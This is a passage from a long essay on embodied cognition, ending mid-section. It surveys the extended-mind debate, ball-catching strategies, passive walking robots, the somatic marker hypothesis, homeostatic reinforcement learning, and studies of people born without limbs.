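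The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to counting the body or tools as part of thinking because they interact with the brain. They argue that something can influence a process without being part of it, however close the connection. Otherwise, they joke, a pencil would think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. In a thermostat, for example, a metal strip bends in response to the room's temperature and affects that temperature in turn, but the bending happens only in the strip. A hand or a notebook could likewise interact constantly with a brain that does all the thinking.

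Clark replies that neither a pencil nor a single neuron thinks, but either can be part of a system that does. He judges each part by its role in the whole. His best-known example, published with David Chalmers in 1998, is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful facts in a notebook that he trusts and carries everywhere. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up which street it is on, whereas other people remember it. If Otto uses the notebook as other people use memory, Clark sees no good reason to exclude it from Otto's mind just because it is outside his skin.

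Adams and Aizawa think this description of the role is too coarse. Ink marks mean something only because people have agreed on what they mean, but Adams and Aizawa think a brain's memories must have meaning without such agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ideas that are easy to confuse. The first is that thinking takes place in the notebook, and the second is that the notebook is part of a system that thinks. Adams and Aizawa mostly attack the first, and Clark defends the second.

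The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both expect Otto to reach the museum with his notebook and to get lost without it. An experiment could hardly decide between them, because they disagree about what counts as part of his mind. Whether the notebook counts matters in practice mainly to someone who wants to list everything a substitute for Otto would have to include.

### Two ways to catch a ball

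Supporters of the replacement claim often start with baseball. An outfielder stands far from the batter and has to run to where a high ball is coming down. Suppose the ball leaves the bat at 20 metres per second both upwards and towards the fielder, who is 100 metres away. For simplicity, we ignore air resistance, round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, and assume the ball is hit and caught at the fielder's eye level.

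One kind of fielder computes the trajectory:

1. Gravity takes 2 seconds to stop a ball rising at 20 metres per second, and the fall takes another 2, so the flight lasts 4 seconds.
2. In 4 seconds the ball travels 4 × 20 = 80 metres from the batter.
3. The landing point is therefore 20 metres in front of the fielder, who runs there.

This fielder needs good estimates of both speeds and of gravity, and on a real field would also have to allow for the air.

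Another kind of fielder just watches the ball's image, which we can picture on an upright glass screen one metre in front of the fielder's eyes. The image's height on the screen, *h*, in metres, is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. For three fielders who stand still, *h* changes as follows.

| Seconds after the hit | Fielder at 70 m | Fielder at 80 m | Fielder at 100 m |
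|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The fielder at 80 metres, where the ball will land, sees its image rise by a steady 25 centimetres a second. For the fielder at 70 metres, the image rises faster and faster, and the ball goes overhead. For the fielder at 100 metres, the rise slows down, and the ball drops short. A fielder can therefore reach the ball by running back if the image speeds up and forwards if it slows down. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* credits this rule to Chapman, and psychologists call it optical acceleration cancellation.

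Now let the fielder at 100 metres follow the rule. The image starts by rising 0.2 metres a second. To keep it rising at that rate, the distance *d* between fielder and ball must satisfy

0.2*t* = (20*t* − 5*t*²) / *d*, so *d* = 100 − 25*t*

where *t* is the time in seconds since the hit. The gap has to shrink by 25 metres a second. The ball covers 20 of those, so the fielder runs forwards at 5 metres a second. After 4 seconds the gap is zero and the fielder is at the 80-metre mark with the ball, without having worked out either number. Another steady rate would also do, provided the fielder could run fast enough. It is the height of the image on the screen that must rise steadily, though. The angle of the fielder's gaze rises at a decreasing rate, as McLeod, Reed and Dienes point out.

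Real fielders behave much like this. Studies cited in *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* found that catchers adjust their speed to keep the image's acceleration close to zero. But a fielder who predicted the landing point would often run a similar path, so in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) changed the ball's vertical motion mid-flight. The participants were eight varsity baseball players and four varsity softball players, all wearing headsets (Brown University, 2010). Their running matched optical acceleration cancellation but not trajectory prediction or a third theory, in which fielders run so that the ball's image traces a straight line.

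Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, got a different result by changing gravity. Eleven people ran to intercept virtual footballs that fell under normal gravity or gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker. A fielder who only cancels acceleration needs no assumption about gravity, but the model they proposed does. At the moment of launch, it estimates the time left before the ball comes down as

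time left = 2*s*ω / (*g*θ)

where *s* is the ball's diameter, ω is how fast the line of sight to it is rising, *g* is gravity and θ is the angle the ball fills in the eye. If gravity is 10 per cent weaker, a ball that stays up for 3.5 seconds starts upwards more slowly than usual. Someone who assumed normal gravity would expect it after 3.15 seconds. The participants' paths and timing fitted this model well.

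That result is hard to explain if fielders never predict anything. But the experimenters hid the ball for the last tenth of its flight and asked people to press a button when they thought it was back at eye level, a task that depends more on prediction than an ordinary catch does. Their model also keeps revising its estimate as the fielder runs, rather than computing it once beforehand. The simpler theory doesn't fully explain how fielders decide whether a ball is worth running for. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that they don't base this judgement on optical acceleration cancellation. People may well use both methods, depending on the task.

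### Legs that need almost no instructions

A walking robot can also be built to compute a great deal or very little. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo computed a great deal, because its on-board computer constantly monitored and controlled the angle of every joint. But toys that walk down a ramp without a motor date back to at least 1888, according to *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2004).

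In the late 1980s the aeronautical engineer Tad McGeer developed such toys into machines with knees. One leg carries the weight while the other swings forwards from the hip like a pendulum, straightens and lands. Each footfall loses some energy, which the machine regains by walking downhill. McGeer's machine had four legs that moved in two pairs, which kept it from falling sideways. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) described the first such machine to walk on two legs.

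Morphological computation is work done by a body's shape and mechanics that a controller would otherwise have to compute. To find out how much of this work a body could still do on level ground, Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers*, described three robots that used small power sources instead of the downhill slope that powers passive walkers. The Cornell University robot stores energy in a spring and releases it to push off from the back ankle when the front foot lands. It has no hip motor, its program is 68 lines long, and its sensors supply only about 20 bits of information per step.

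Researchers usually compare walkers of different sizes by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance. The Cornell robot used 11 watts, weighed about 124 newtons and walked at 0.4 metres per second, so its cost of transport was 11 / (124 × 0.4), or about 0.2. The mechanical cost of transport counts only the work that motors or muscles put into the movement.

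| Walker | Total energy cost | Mechanical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Human | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Honda's Asimo (estimates) | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |

The human figure for total energy comes from measurements of oxygen use. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) estimated Asimo's figure from its weight, battery and speed rather than measuring it. The third robot, from MIT, had a total energy figure of 10.5, because it weighed less than three kilograms and carried a powerful computer. The Delft robot lost most of its energy in reducing the pressure of the gas that drove it. A robot can therefore need little mechanical work to walk, as all three did, and still use a lot of energy in total.

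The Cornell robot could only walk forwards, while Asimo could also turn, stop and climb stairs. Even at its best, the Cornell robot succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts. But it does show that steady walking on a flat floor can take very little control if the legs have the right shape and weight, and the same may be true of people.

A suitable body can also shorten learning. The MIT robot could already walk downhill with its ankles locked, and it learned to walk on flat ground by making small changes to 35 numbers. This usually took about ten minutes, or 600 steps, without any simulation.

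### Robots without a map

Brooks applied a similar idea to navigation. He was reacting against Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Shakey moved around a room, avoiding blocks or pushing them. A camera took an image, a computer turned the image into a symbolic model, and a program called STRIPS used the model to plan what to do. Some tasks took days, even though the researchers had arranged the room to make the images easy to process.

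Brooks thought robots could do without an internal model of the world. In his robot Allen, the sensors connected directly to three layers of behaviour. One layer, Wander, sent Allen in a random direction. Explore steered it towards a target and could override Wander. Avoid made it stop and turn whenever something was in the way. Allen had no central plan, but the competition between the layers produced flexible behaviour that looked purposeful. Brooks's slogan was that a robot can "use the world as its own model", meaning that it doesn't need to remember where a chair is if it can sense the chair when it gets there.

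The approach did well commercially. Brooks co-founded iRobot, whose early Roomba vacuum cleaners moved around a room using simple reactions, such as turning away after a bump. But in 2015 the company introduced a Roomba that used a camera to build a map of the floor, so it could clean in rows and resume where it left off after recharging.

The philosopher Mohan Matthen's objection to Brooks helps explain the change. If an animal knows how to get from A to B and from A to C, and works out from this how to get from B to C, it seems to need some inner record of how the three places are related, because at B it can't sense the whole route. Brooks's own robots may also have used representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their layers sent one another signals that amounted to "go ahead" or "stop". So Brooks showed that useful behaviour can require much less inner modelling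 than Shakey's designers assumed, but not that intelligence in general can do without it.

### Does the body replace computation or add to it?

Even the successful examples aren't clear evidence for replacement. A fielder who watches the ball's image uses a rule to turn an input, the change in the image's speed, into an output, a change of pace. That is a computation in the ordinary sense, though a much shorter one than working out a trajectory. Allen's layers also compute in this sense.

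The walking machines are a harder case, because no program moves their legs on the ramp. One could say that the legs compute, since their motion solves the equations for a pair of linked pendulums. That would fit Brock's view that the body does some of the computing. The embodied view would then extend the computational theory rather than rival it, because the computer would include the legs.

This makes the idea of computation rather too broad, though, since by the same reasoning the planets compute their orbits. Legs also fail Piccinini's test of medium independence, as Watt's governor does, because they have to support a body's weight. It seems better to say that good legs remove the need for a computation than that they carry one out.

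On that reading, the replacement claim is true of part of walking, but that doesn't show it is true of planning a journey or understanding a sentence. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on embodied cognition argues more generally that evidence of the body's effects doesn't by itself show that traditional cognitive science is badly mistaken.

### Turning a sphere inside out

Abstract thought is the hardest case for replacement, the idea that interaction with the world can take the place of mental representations. Clark supports the embodied approach, but in 1994 he and Josefa Toribio argued that some problems are "representation-hungry". People can think about unicorns, or about what would happen if they sawed through a tree from the other side. They can't use the world as its own model in either case, because unicorns don't exist and the cut hasn't been made.

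George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argue that people understand abstract things through metaphors that ultimately rest on bodily experience. A child who knows about running can grasp what an election is by thinking of it as a race, with runners who start too fast or trip their rivals. Lakoff and Johnson infer that creatures with very different bodies, such as spherical ones, would lack some human concepts. No such creatures exist to test this, and a metaphor may help someone learn a concept without being part of it. It is also hard to name any movement or sensation that belongs to the meaning of "justice". Barsalou and others have proposed ways to analyse such concepts, but the matter is far from settled.

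The philosopher Peter Wolfendale thinks much of the embodied school undervalues abstraction. He agrees with its supporters that making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen is more typical of human problem-solving than proving a theorem. But in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* (Wolfendale, 2021) he accuses them of confusing what enables thought with what limits it. People may first learn about shape by handling things, but that doesn't mean they can only think about shapes they could handle.

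Wolfendale's example is a theorem of Stephen Smale's, which implies that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing, as long as its surface can pass through itself. No physical object can do this, and when Smale proved the theorem, nobody could picture how to do it. Several mathematicians eventually found a way together, including Bernard Morin, who was blind. Wolfendale takes this to show that people can think about the same abstract object even when they come to it through different senses, and he sees no reason why aliens or AI systems couldn't think about it too.

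Morin's example counts against the idea that a particular kind of body determines which thoughts are possible. It is weaker evidence that thinking needs no body at all, since he could still learn about shapes with his hands.

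## Do bodily needs shape what minds do?

A body needs food, water, warmth and rest to survive. Many critics of the computational theory think these needs matter more to the mind than limbs do. They argue that an organism that can die has something at stake, and that what is at stake determines what it attends to, learns and values. For example, a thirsty hiker notices the sound of a stream she would have ignored an hour earlier, and later remembers where it was. A computer can store the locations of streams, but they don't matter to it.

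Bodily needs might explain which goals a mind has, such as finding water, without adding to its skill in reaching them. Or they might be necessary for any competence, so that a system without needs couldn't tell which facts are relevant to a problem. Evidence about thirst or fear mostly supports the first view. Showing that a machine without needs can't be intelligent would take much more evidence.

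### From Turing's robot to the living cell

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing imagined building a thinking machine by replacing each part of a person with machinery, including television cameras, microphones and wheels. The machine could roam the countryside and find things out for itself, but it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. Turing thought this plan too slow and impractical. He proposed starting with a "brain" that had hardly any body and trying it on games, mathematics, code-breaking and languages, though he suspected that learning languages depended rather too much on senses and movement for such a machine.

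Dreyfus thought the lack of needs was a much deeper problem. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that facts are not important in themselves. The smell of gas in a room matters more than the colour of the carpet because of what people need. He also denied that people start out with a list of needs, as a program starts with a list of goals. Someone may feel restless for months and discover what he was missing only when he falls in love, so a programmer could not have specified that need in advance.

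The philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that understanding language required more than a large stock of facts. A story about guilt or self-respect makes sense to readers who care about such things, and he argued that only a being that cares who it is can care about them.

Neither argument explains where caring comes from. The enactive account, which Varela and Thompson helped to develop, traces it to metabolism. On this view, a living thing is "autopoietic", meaning it continually makes its own parts. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how this works in a single cell. The cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, which fold and assemble into working machinery only if the chemistry inside the cell is right. The chemistry stays right only because the membrane lets some substances through and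 keeps others out, and the membrane is itself made of those proteins and fats. If any part of this loop fails for long, the cell dies.

A cell therefore has to keep working to go on existing. The philosopher Hans Jonas spoke of "needful freedom", a degree of self-determination that comes with constant need. Sugar is food for a bacterium because of how the bacterium keeps itself going, not because of the sugar molecule alone. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* defines embodiment partly as dependence on an environment, which therefore matters to the organism itself.

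### Four decks of cards

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that the body also guides deliberate choices. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes his patient EVR, who had a brain tumour and lost the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. EVR scored normally or better on tests of memory, attention and reasoning. But he could no longer plan ahead, and he tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners. He and similar patients also had trouble expressing emotion and experiencing feelings.

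Damasio proposed that people normally rely on "somatic markers". When someone considers a risky option, the body reacts, perhaps with a tightening stomach, and this marks the option as bad before the person has carefully weighed the pros and cons. The person can then concentrate on the remaining options. Damasio also allowed for an "as-if loop", in which the brain predicts the body's reaction and uses the prediction without waiting for the body to react.

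Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with what became known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players receive a loan of $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. They know that some decks are worse than others, but not which ones or how long the game will last. Every card wins money, and some also carry a penalty. The payoffs below follow the schedule in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

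| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

In the first study, 44 healthy people gradually moved towards decks C and D, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring A and B. A second study measured sweating through the electrical conductance of the skin. Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a bad deck, but the patients did not.

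In a third study, in 1997, the experimenters stopped the game every ten cards or so and asked players what they thought was going on. Healthy players began sweating ahead of bad choices and favouring the good decks before they could explain the game. About 30 per cent of them never worked it out but still performed normally. Half of the patients did work it out but still chose badly. The results seemed to show that bodily signals could guide people's choices before they consciously understood the game, and that understanding it was useless without those signals.

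Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the experimenters had asked the wrong questions. "Tell me all you know about what is going on" is vague, and players may not mention a hunch they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the one they would choose if they could only draw from one. At every point they checked, most of the students already knew which decks had been best so far, and their answers showed this more reliably than their choices did. The knowledge students could report was enough to explain how well they played without unconscious bodily signals, though Maia and McClelland didn't claim to have ruled such signals out.

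They also explained the patients' results differently. Deck B gives nine wins of $100 before its first penalty, so players have good reason to prefer it at first and must switch later. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble dropping a habit that used to pay.

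Even the sweating has another explanation, because the bad decks in the original game also have the biggest swings between winning and losing. When other researchers redesigned the game so that the good decks had the biggest swings, players sweated more before choosing the good decks but still chose them.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that Maia and McClelland had repeated only part of the 1997 experiment, without patients or skin measurements, and that the hypothesis doesn't require markers to be unconscious. Both points are fair, but they don't restore the hypothesis's best evidence. Dunn and colleagues also found too few experiments showing that signals from the body cause better choices in the game rather than just accompany them. The as-if loop makes such evidence harder to interpret, because if the brain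 can use a prediction of the body's reaction, a good decision doesn't show that the body contributed anything at the time.

### A mouse with a racing heart

The psychologist William James proposed in 1884 that emotion starts in the body. He thought we are afraid of a bear because we run from it, rather than the other way round. This is hard to test because it requires changing the body without directly affecting the brain, and most drugs that speed up the heart also act elsewhere.

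Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, used light to control the heartbeat of mice. They used a virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the animals' heart muscle. Each mouse wore a small vest with a light over its chest, and every flash that reached the heart made it beat. The light drove the heart at 900 beats a minute in half-second bursts, with pauses between them. Control mice wore the same light but lacked the protein.

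The racing heart was not unpleasant in itself. Mice spent as much time in the half of a box where the light came on as in the other half, and they moved around normally. Their behaviour changed only when there was danger. On a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, the paced mice avoided the exposed arms more than the control mice did. In a separate test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. Pacing made no difference until the experimenters added a 10 per cent chance of a mild shock. The control mice then kept pressing, but the eight paced mice slowed down, and three of them gave up before the end.

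Pacing the heart at 660 beats a minute, within a mouse's ordinary range, had no such effect in the maze. Hsueh and colleagues also found that the fast pacing increased activity in the posterior insula, a brain region that processes signals from inside the body. When they suppressed that region, the paced mice behaved less anxiously.

This experiment provides the kind of causal evidence that the card game lacked. It shows that, at least in mice, interoception (sensing the body's inner state) can change how much risk an animal will take for a drink. The effect depends on how the brain interprets the situation, since the same heartbeat made no difference in a safe box. It also passes through the insula, so a false signal delivered there might well change behaviour in the same way. *Cardiac optogenetics* (Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote, 2023), a commentary on the experiment, also describes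 the insula as mediating the mice's apprehensive behaviour. The heart seems to supply information that affects a choice, but the experiment doesn't show that only a heart could supply it.

### What is a drink worth?

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) presents a mathematical model of the connection between needs and learning. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reinforcement learning theory doesn't specify where the reward comes from. A programmer usually assigns it, for example by giving one point for winning a game, but in the paper's model it comes from the state of the body.

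Homeostasis is the regulation of inner conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the limits that keep an organism alive. Each condition has a set point, its ideal level. The drive is the distance between the present level and the set point, and the reward for any outcome is the fall in drive:

drive = |set point − present level|

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose a drink adds 3 units of water to an animal's body. Its reward depends on how much water the animal lacks.

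| Deficit before the drink | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

So the same drink is worth having or worth avoiding, depending on the animal's condition. But this simple version gives the same reward for a deficit of 5 as for a deficit of 3, and it ignores every need except thirst. The full model combines all the needs into one drive:

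*D* = (|*d*₁|ⁿ + |*d*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

where each *d* is the distance of one condition from its set point, and *n* and *m* are constants, with *n* greater than *m* and *m* greater than 1. If we take *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 as an illustration, an animal that is only thirsty has a drive equal to its deficit squared. The drink now earns 25 − 4 = 21 when the deficit is 5, but only 9 when it is 3. If the animal also has a food deficit of 5, its drive falls from about 35.4 to 25.3, and the drink earns only about 10. Keramati and Gutkin chose this form because animals behave in much this way. Deprivation makes a reward more attractive, and an unrelated need makes it less so.

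They also proved that an animal which collects as much reward as possible will keep as close as possible to its set points, provided that it discounts rewards, giving them less weight the later they come. Suppose an animal with a drive of 5 can drink its fill now and earn 5, or wait until its drive reaches 20, lose 15, and then drink its fill and earn 20. Without discounting, both plans add up to 5, although waiting might kill the animal. If a reward one step later counts for only nine-tenths as much, drinking now still earns 5, but waiting earns −15 + 0.9 × 20 = 3.

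The model can explain how animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, researchers gave animals the same cue each day for eight days, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned the same response, because warming up early kept them closer to their set point over the day.

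*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later used the model to explain how the response of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward, depends on both the taste of salt and how much the animal needs it.

Artificial agents can run on the same principle. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses such agents to simulate eating over long periods. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, mentions a design in which each need has its own learner and the learners compete to choose the next action.

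*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tested when simulated agents would help each other. The agents have bodies that can deteriorate, and the worse an agent's condition becomes, the harder it is for the agent to look after itself. Agents learned to help only when a partner's distress also worsened their own condition; observing the partner's inner condition was not enough. This is roughly what Dreyfus and Haugeland would have expected, since knowing about another's need did not give the agents a reason to act on it. But a programmer could add that reason by making each agent's condition depend on its partner's.

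### Can only living things tell what is relevant?

In perhaps the boldest version of the objection, the biologist and philosopher Jaeger argues that only a living agent can face and solve the "problem of relevance", which is how to tell which of countless facts matter to what it should do.

He begins his argument by distinguishing small worlds from large ones. Chess is a small world because its rules define the possible positions and what counts as winning. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading. Most problems there have no clear definition, so an organism has to work out what a problem is before it can solve it. An algorithm could search for the relevant facts, but it would first need a specification of where to search and what to look for. Choosing those is another problem of relevance, which would need another search, and so on without end.

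Jaeger thinks living things escape this regress because they have to stay alive. Even a bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins, and the difference matters to it. An algorithm has only the target someone gave it, and nothing is at stake for the algorithm because people can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. Jaeger concludes that a better or larger program would not help, and that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will probably come from a biological laboratory.

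The bacterium is a less helpful example than it seems, because training can end the regress in a similar way to evolution. The bacterium avoids the regress without reasoning because it inherits receptors that respond to some chemicals and not to others. Over a very long time, bacteria with worse receptors left fewer descendants. A spam filter learns from examples which features of a message matter, so nobody has to list them first. The filter sorts messages without caring whether its owner reads them.

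Jaeger could fairly answer that a person defined the filter's problem and chose its target. That is true, but the filter sorts just as well whoever chose the target. His point would be stronger if programs could handle only narrow, fully specified tasks. But programs with no bodily needs can already make sense of many loosely worded requests, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this is strictly impossible.

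His conclusion also depends partly on his definition of general intelligence, which includes reasoning and learning, but also "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". If general intelligence requires having goals of one's own, and only living things have such goals, then no ordinary program can be generally intelligent, however well it performs. A system without goals of its own could still meet a standard based only on results, for example by writing excellent software for other people's purposes.

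### Whose temperature is it?

A natural reply to Jaeger is that a need can be written as an objective. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) does this by treating the agent's distance from its ideal inner state as a quantity to minimise, so nobody has to design a separate reward for each step. If the objective counts surpluses as well as shortages, an agent that has eaten too much will try to get back to its set point. If it counts only shortages, the agent will leave the surplus alone, and the penalty for a drink it doesn't need will be 0 instead of 3.

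Critics can reply that this supports their view, because the programmer decides whether a surplus matters, while for an animal that depends on what the surplus does to its body. They can also object that a simulated need is about the wrong thing. A thought experiment helps explain this second objection.

Suppose a woman pulls up her blankets on a cold night to keep warm. Without telling her, someone copies her and her room, atom by atom, into a perfect computer simulation. The copy goes on pulling up simulated blankets to regulate a simulated temperature. But the computer has a real temperature, and if its cooling system fails, the copy will cease to exist without having done anything to prevent it. Unlike the woman, whose efforts protect the body that keeps her alive, the copy protects only a set of numbers.

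The example shows that a system can have a need that isn't about what actually sustains it. The copy keeps warm as well as the original does, so the example doesn't show that she is stupid. Within the simulation, she would die if she failed to keep warm. In principle, someone could tell her about the computer and give her control of its fan. She would then have a need that concerned the machine itself, as would a robot whose program monitored its own battery and the heat of its motors.

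Some critics think this is possible but harder than it sounds. Engineers design computers so that a program doesn't depend on the details of the chip it runs on, and adding a few sensors restores only a little of that connection. In an organism, every cell works to keep itself alive. Late in his life, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had long defended computational accounts of the mind, suggested that this difference might matter for intelligence. He observed that a computer's parts get power whether or not they have been useful, while neurons may have to compete for what they need. Programmers often simulate competition, so it remains unclear what a real struggle for energy would add. Jaeger thinks a robot with sensors would still fall short, because a program would have to build its own hardware to suit its own goals. He accepts that programs can imitate self-production, but he sees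 no prospect of materials flexible enough for a machine to actually produce itself.

### Wanting and being able

In people, looking after a body does seem to depend on bodily feeling. Children born unable to feel pain often bite their tongues, burn themselves and walk on broken bones, even after adults have explained the danger. They can learn that a stove is hot, but knowing this doesn't interrupt them as pain would. A robot that had to survive on its own for years might need something similar, though an alarm that reliably overrode its other activities might be enough.

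EVR's case also suggests that ability can survive when wanting is impaired. He could still reason well about problems that other people set him, but he had difficulty running his own life. This evidence is only suggestive, because he had spent decades with normal feelings before his illness, and his brain damage may have affected more than emotion. Needs may well have helped him acquire the abilities that survived. A baby explores, imitates and learns to talk partly because it wants food and company. But how people learn doesn't settle whether a system trained differently could acquire the same abilities.

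Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees with Jaeger that organisms maintain themselves while present machines pursue goals that people assign. He draws a different conclusion because he separates intelligence from agency. He argues that intelligence doesn't by itself motivate behaviour, and that evolution produced creatures that act on their own behalf long before it produced intelligent ones. Bacteria, for example, seek energy and reproduce without thinking. Hossaini thinks that a machine that could find its own energy and copy itself could spread like zebra mussels, an invasive shellfish, without being at all intelligent.

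## How much of intelligence survives without a body?

Zebra mussels have bodies and needs but very little intelligence. Nobody has found an intelligence in nature that has no body and no needs, so researchers have to test the body's importance on partial cases. They can study people who lose the use of most of their body, or who grow up without a limb or a sense. Psychologists can also ask volunteers to hold their hands or faces in particular positions, and measure whether this changes what they understand or feel. Language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, are another partial case because they have no limbs and never get hungry.

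Such cases can test whether a certain kind of thinking requires a certain part of the body, or requires a body at all.

### Thinking without moving

People can keep much of their ability to think after they lose the ability to move, which suggests that thinking does not consist mainly of bodily interaction with the world. In locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a brainstem stroke, people stay conscious but lose almost all voluntary movement. After such a stroke in 1995, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid. He composed a memoir in his head and dictated it by blinking while an assistant recited the alphabet.

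Bauby planned each paragraph and remembered it until the assistant came. Whether he did this by computation or in some other way, it is hard to see how bodily interaction could have done it instead. But he had lived an active life for more than forty years before his stroke, so although his case shows that someone can go on thinking without moving, it doesn't show that he could have learned to think that way.

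### Recognising an action you have never performed

People born without a limb are more informative about learning, and they can help test one theory of how we understand other people's actions. Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues discovered "mirror neurons" in macaques, which are active both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees someone else do so. They proposed that we understand actions by direct matching, in which the brain converts the movement we see into the commands we would use to make it ourselves. We know what those commands achieve because we have used them. Rizzolatti's group allowed that people could also recognise actions by sight alone, but not as immediately or as fully. If the theory is right, someone who has never had arms should struggle to recognise what other people are doing with theirs.

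Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five people born without upper limbs. The participants watched clips of an actress miming actions such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. The first clip of each action lasted a third of a second, and the clips got longer until the viewer could name the action. None of the five needed longer clips than people with arms did.

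In a second, much harder test, viewers had to recognise actions such as fishing or playing the violin from films that showed only 12 points of light, attached to an actor's head and main joints. Compared with the control group, three of the five had more trouble with arm actions than with leg actions, but the other two did not. Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that vision could be enough to recognise actions even from such poor images.

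Vannuscorps and Caramazza later changed their minds about the films of dots. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), they added three more people and compared all eight with 27 controls. The result for mimed actions held up. The table gives the median scores for the films of dots, excluding one participant who had neither arms nor legs.

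| Group | Arm actions recognised, out of 20 | Leg actions recognised, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without upper limbs | 10 | 18 |
| Controls | 14 | 17 |

The person with neither arms nor legs did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. The eight people recognised almost all of the same 20 arm actions in ordinary video, so the actions were familiar to them.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that silently imitating a gesture keeps it in mind for longer, much as repeating a phone number under your breath does. This helps when the viewer can't recognise the gesture at once. On this account, the body is a useful aid in bad conditions, a much smaller role than it has under direct matching.

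There are reasons for caution about both halves of this result. Three of the eight people had hands on shortened or missing arms, and one of them had hands that worked normally, so the group had more experience of hand movements than one would expect of people "born without upper limbs". People without arms might also develop unusually good vision to compensate. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because of a patient known as J.R., who had an ordinary body but gradually lost tissue in the brain areas that control movement. Over three years, J.R. found it increasingly hard to perform actions but recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people did.

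Studies of other parts of the body have found similarly mixed results. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* describes people born with facial paralysis who could recognise other people's expressions efficiently. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* reports that people with paralysed legs recognised the sounds of leg actions as well as able-bodied people did, although earlier work had found them less sensitive to moving dots that represented a body.

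The results are less consistent for judging whether a picture shows a left or a right hand. People usually take longer when the hand is in a position that would be awkward for them to copy, which psychologists took as a sign that they imagine moving their own hand. But *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without arms who was as fast and accurate as other people and, like them, slower with the awkward positions. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) found that people born with one hand made more errors than both two-handed people and people who had lost a hand later. Having once had a hand seems to help with some questions about hands, but it isn't necessary for answering them.

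### What a blind person knows about colour

Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, point out that someone who has never thrown a ball has probably seen thousands of balls thrown. A person without arms may therefore understand throwing through vision instead of movement, in which case the concept still depends on bodily experience.

Colour is a better test because we perceive it only through sight. If concepts are made from traces of sensory experience, as Lawrence Barsalou's theory implies, people blind from birth should have almost no concept of red. In 1690, John Locke described a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

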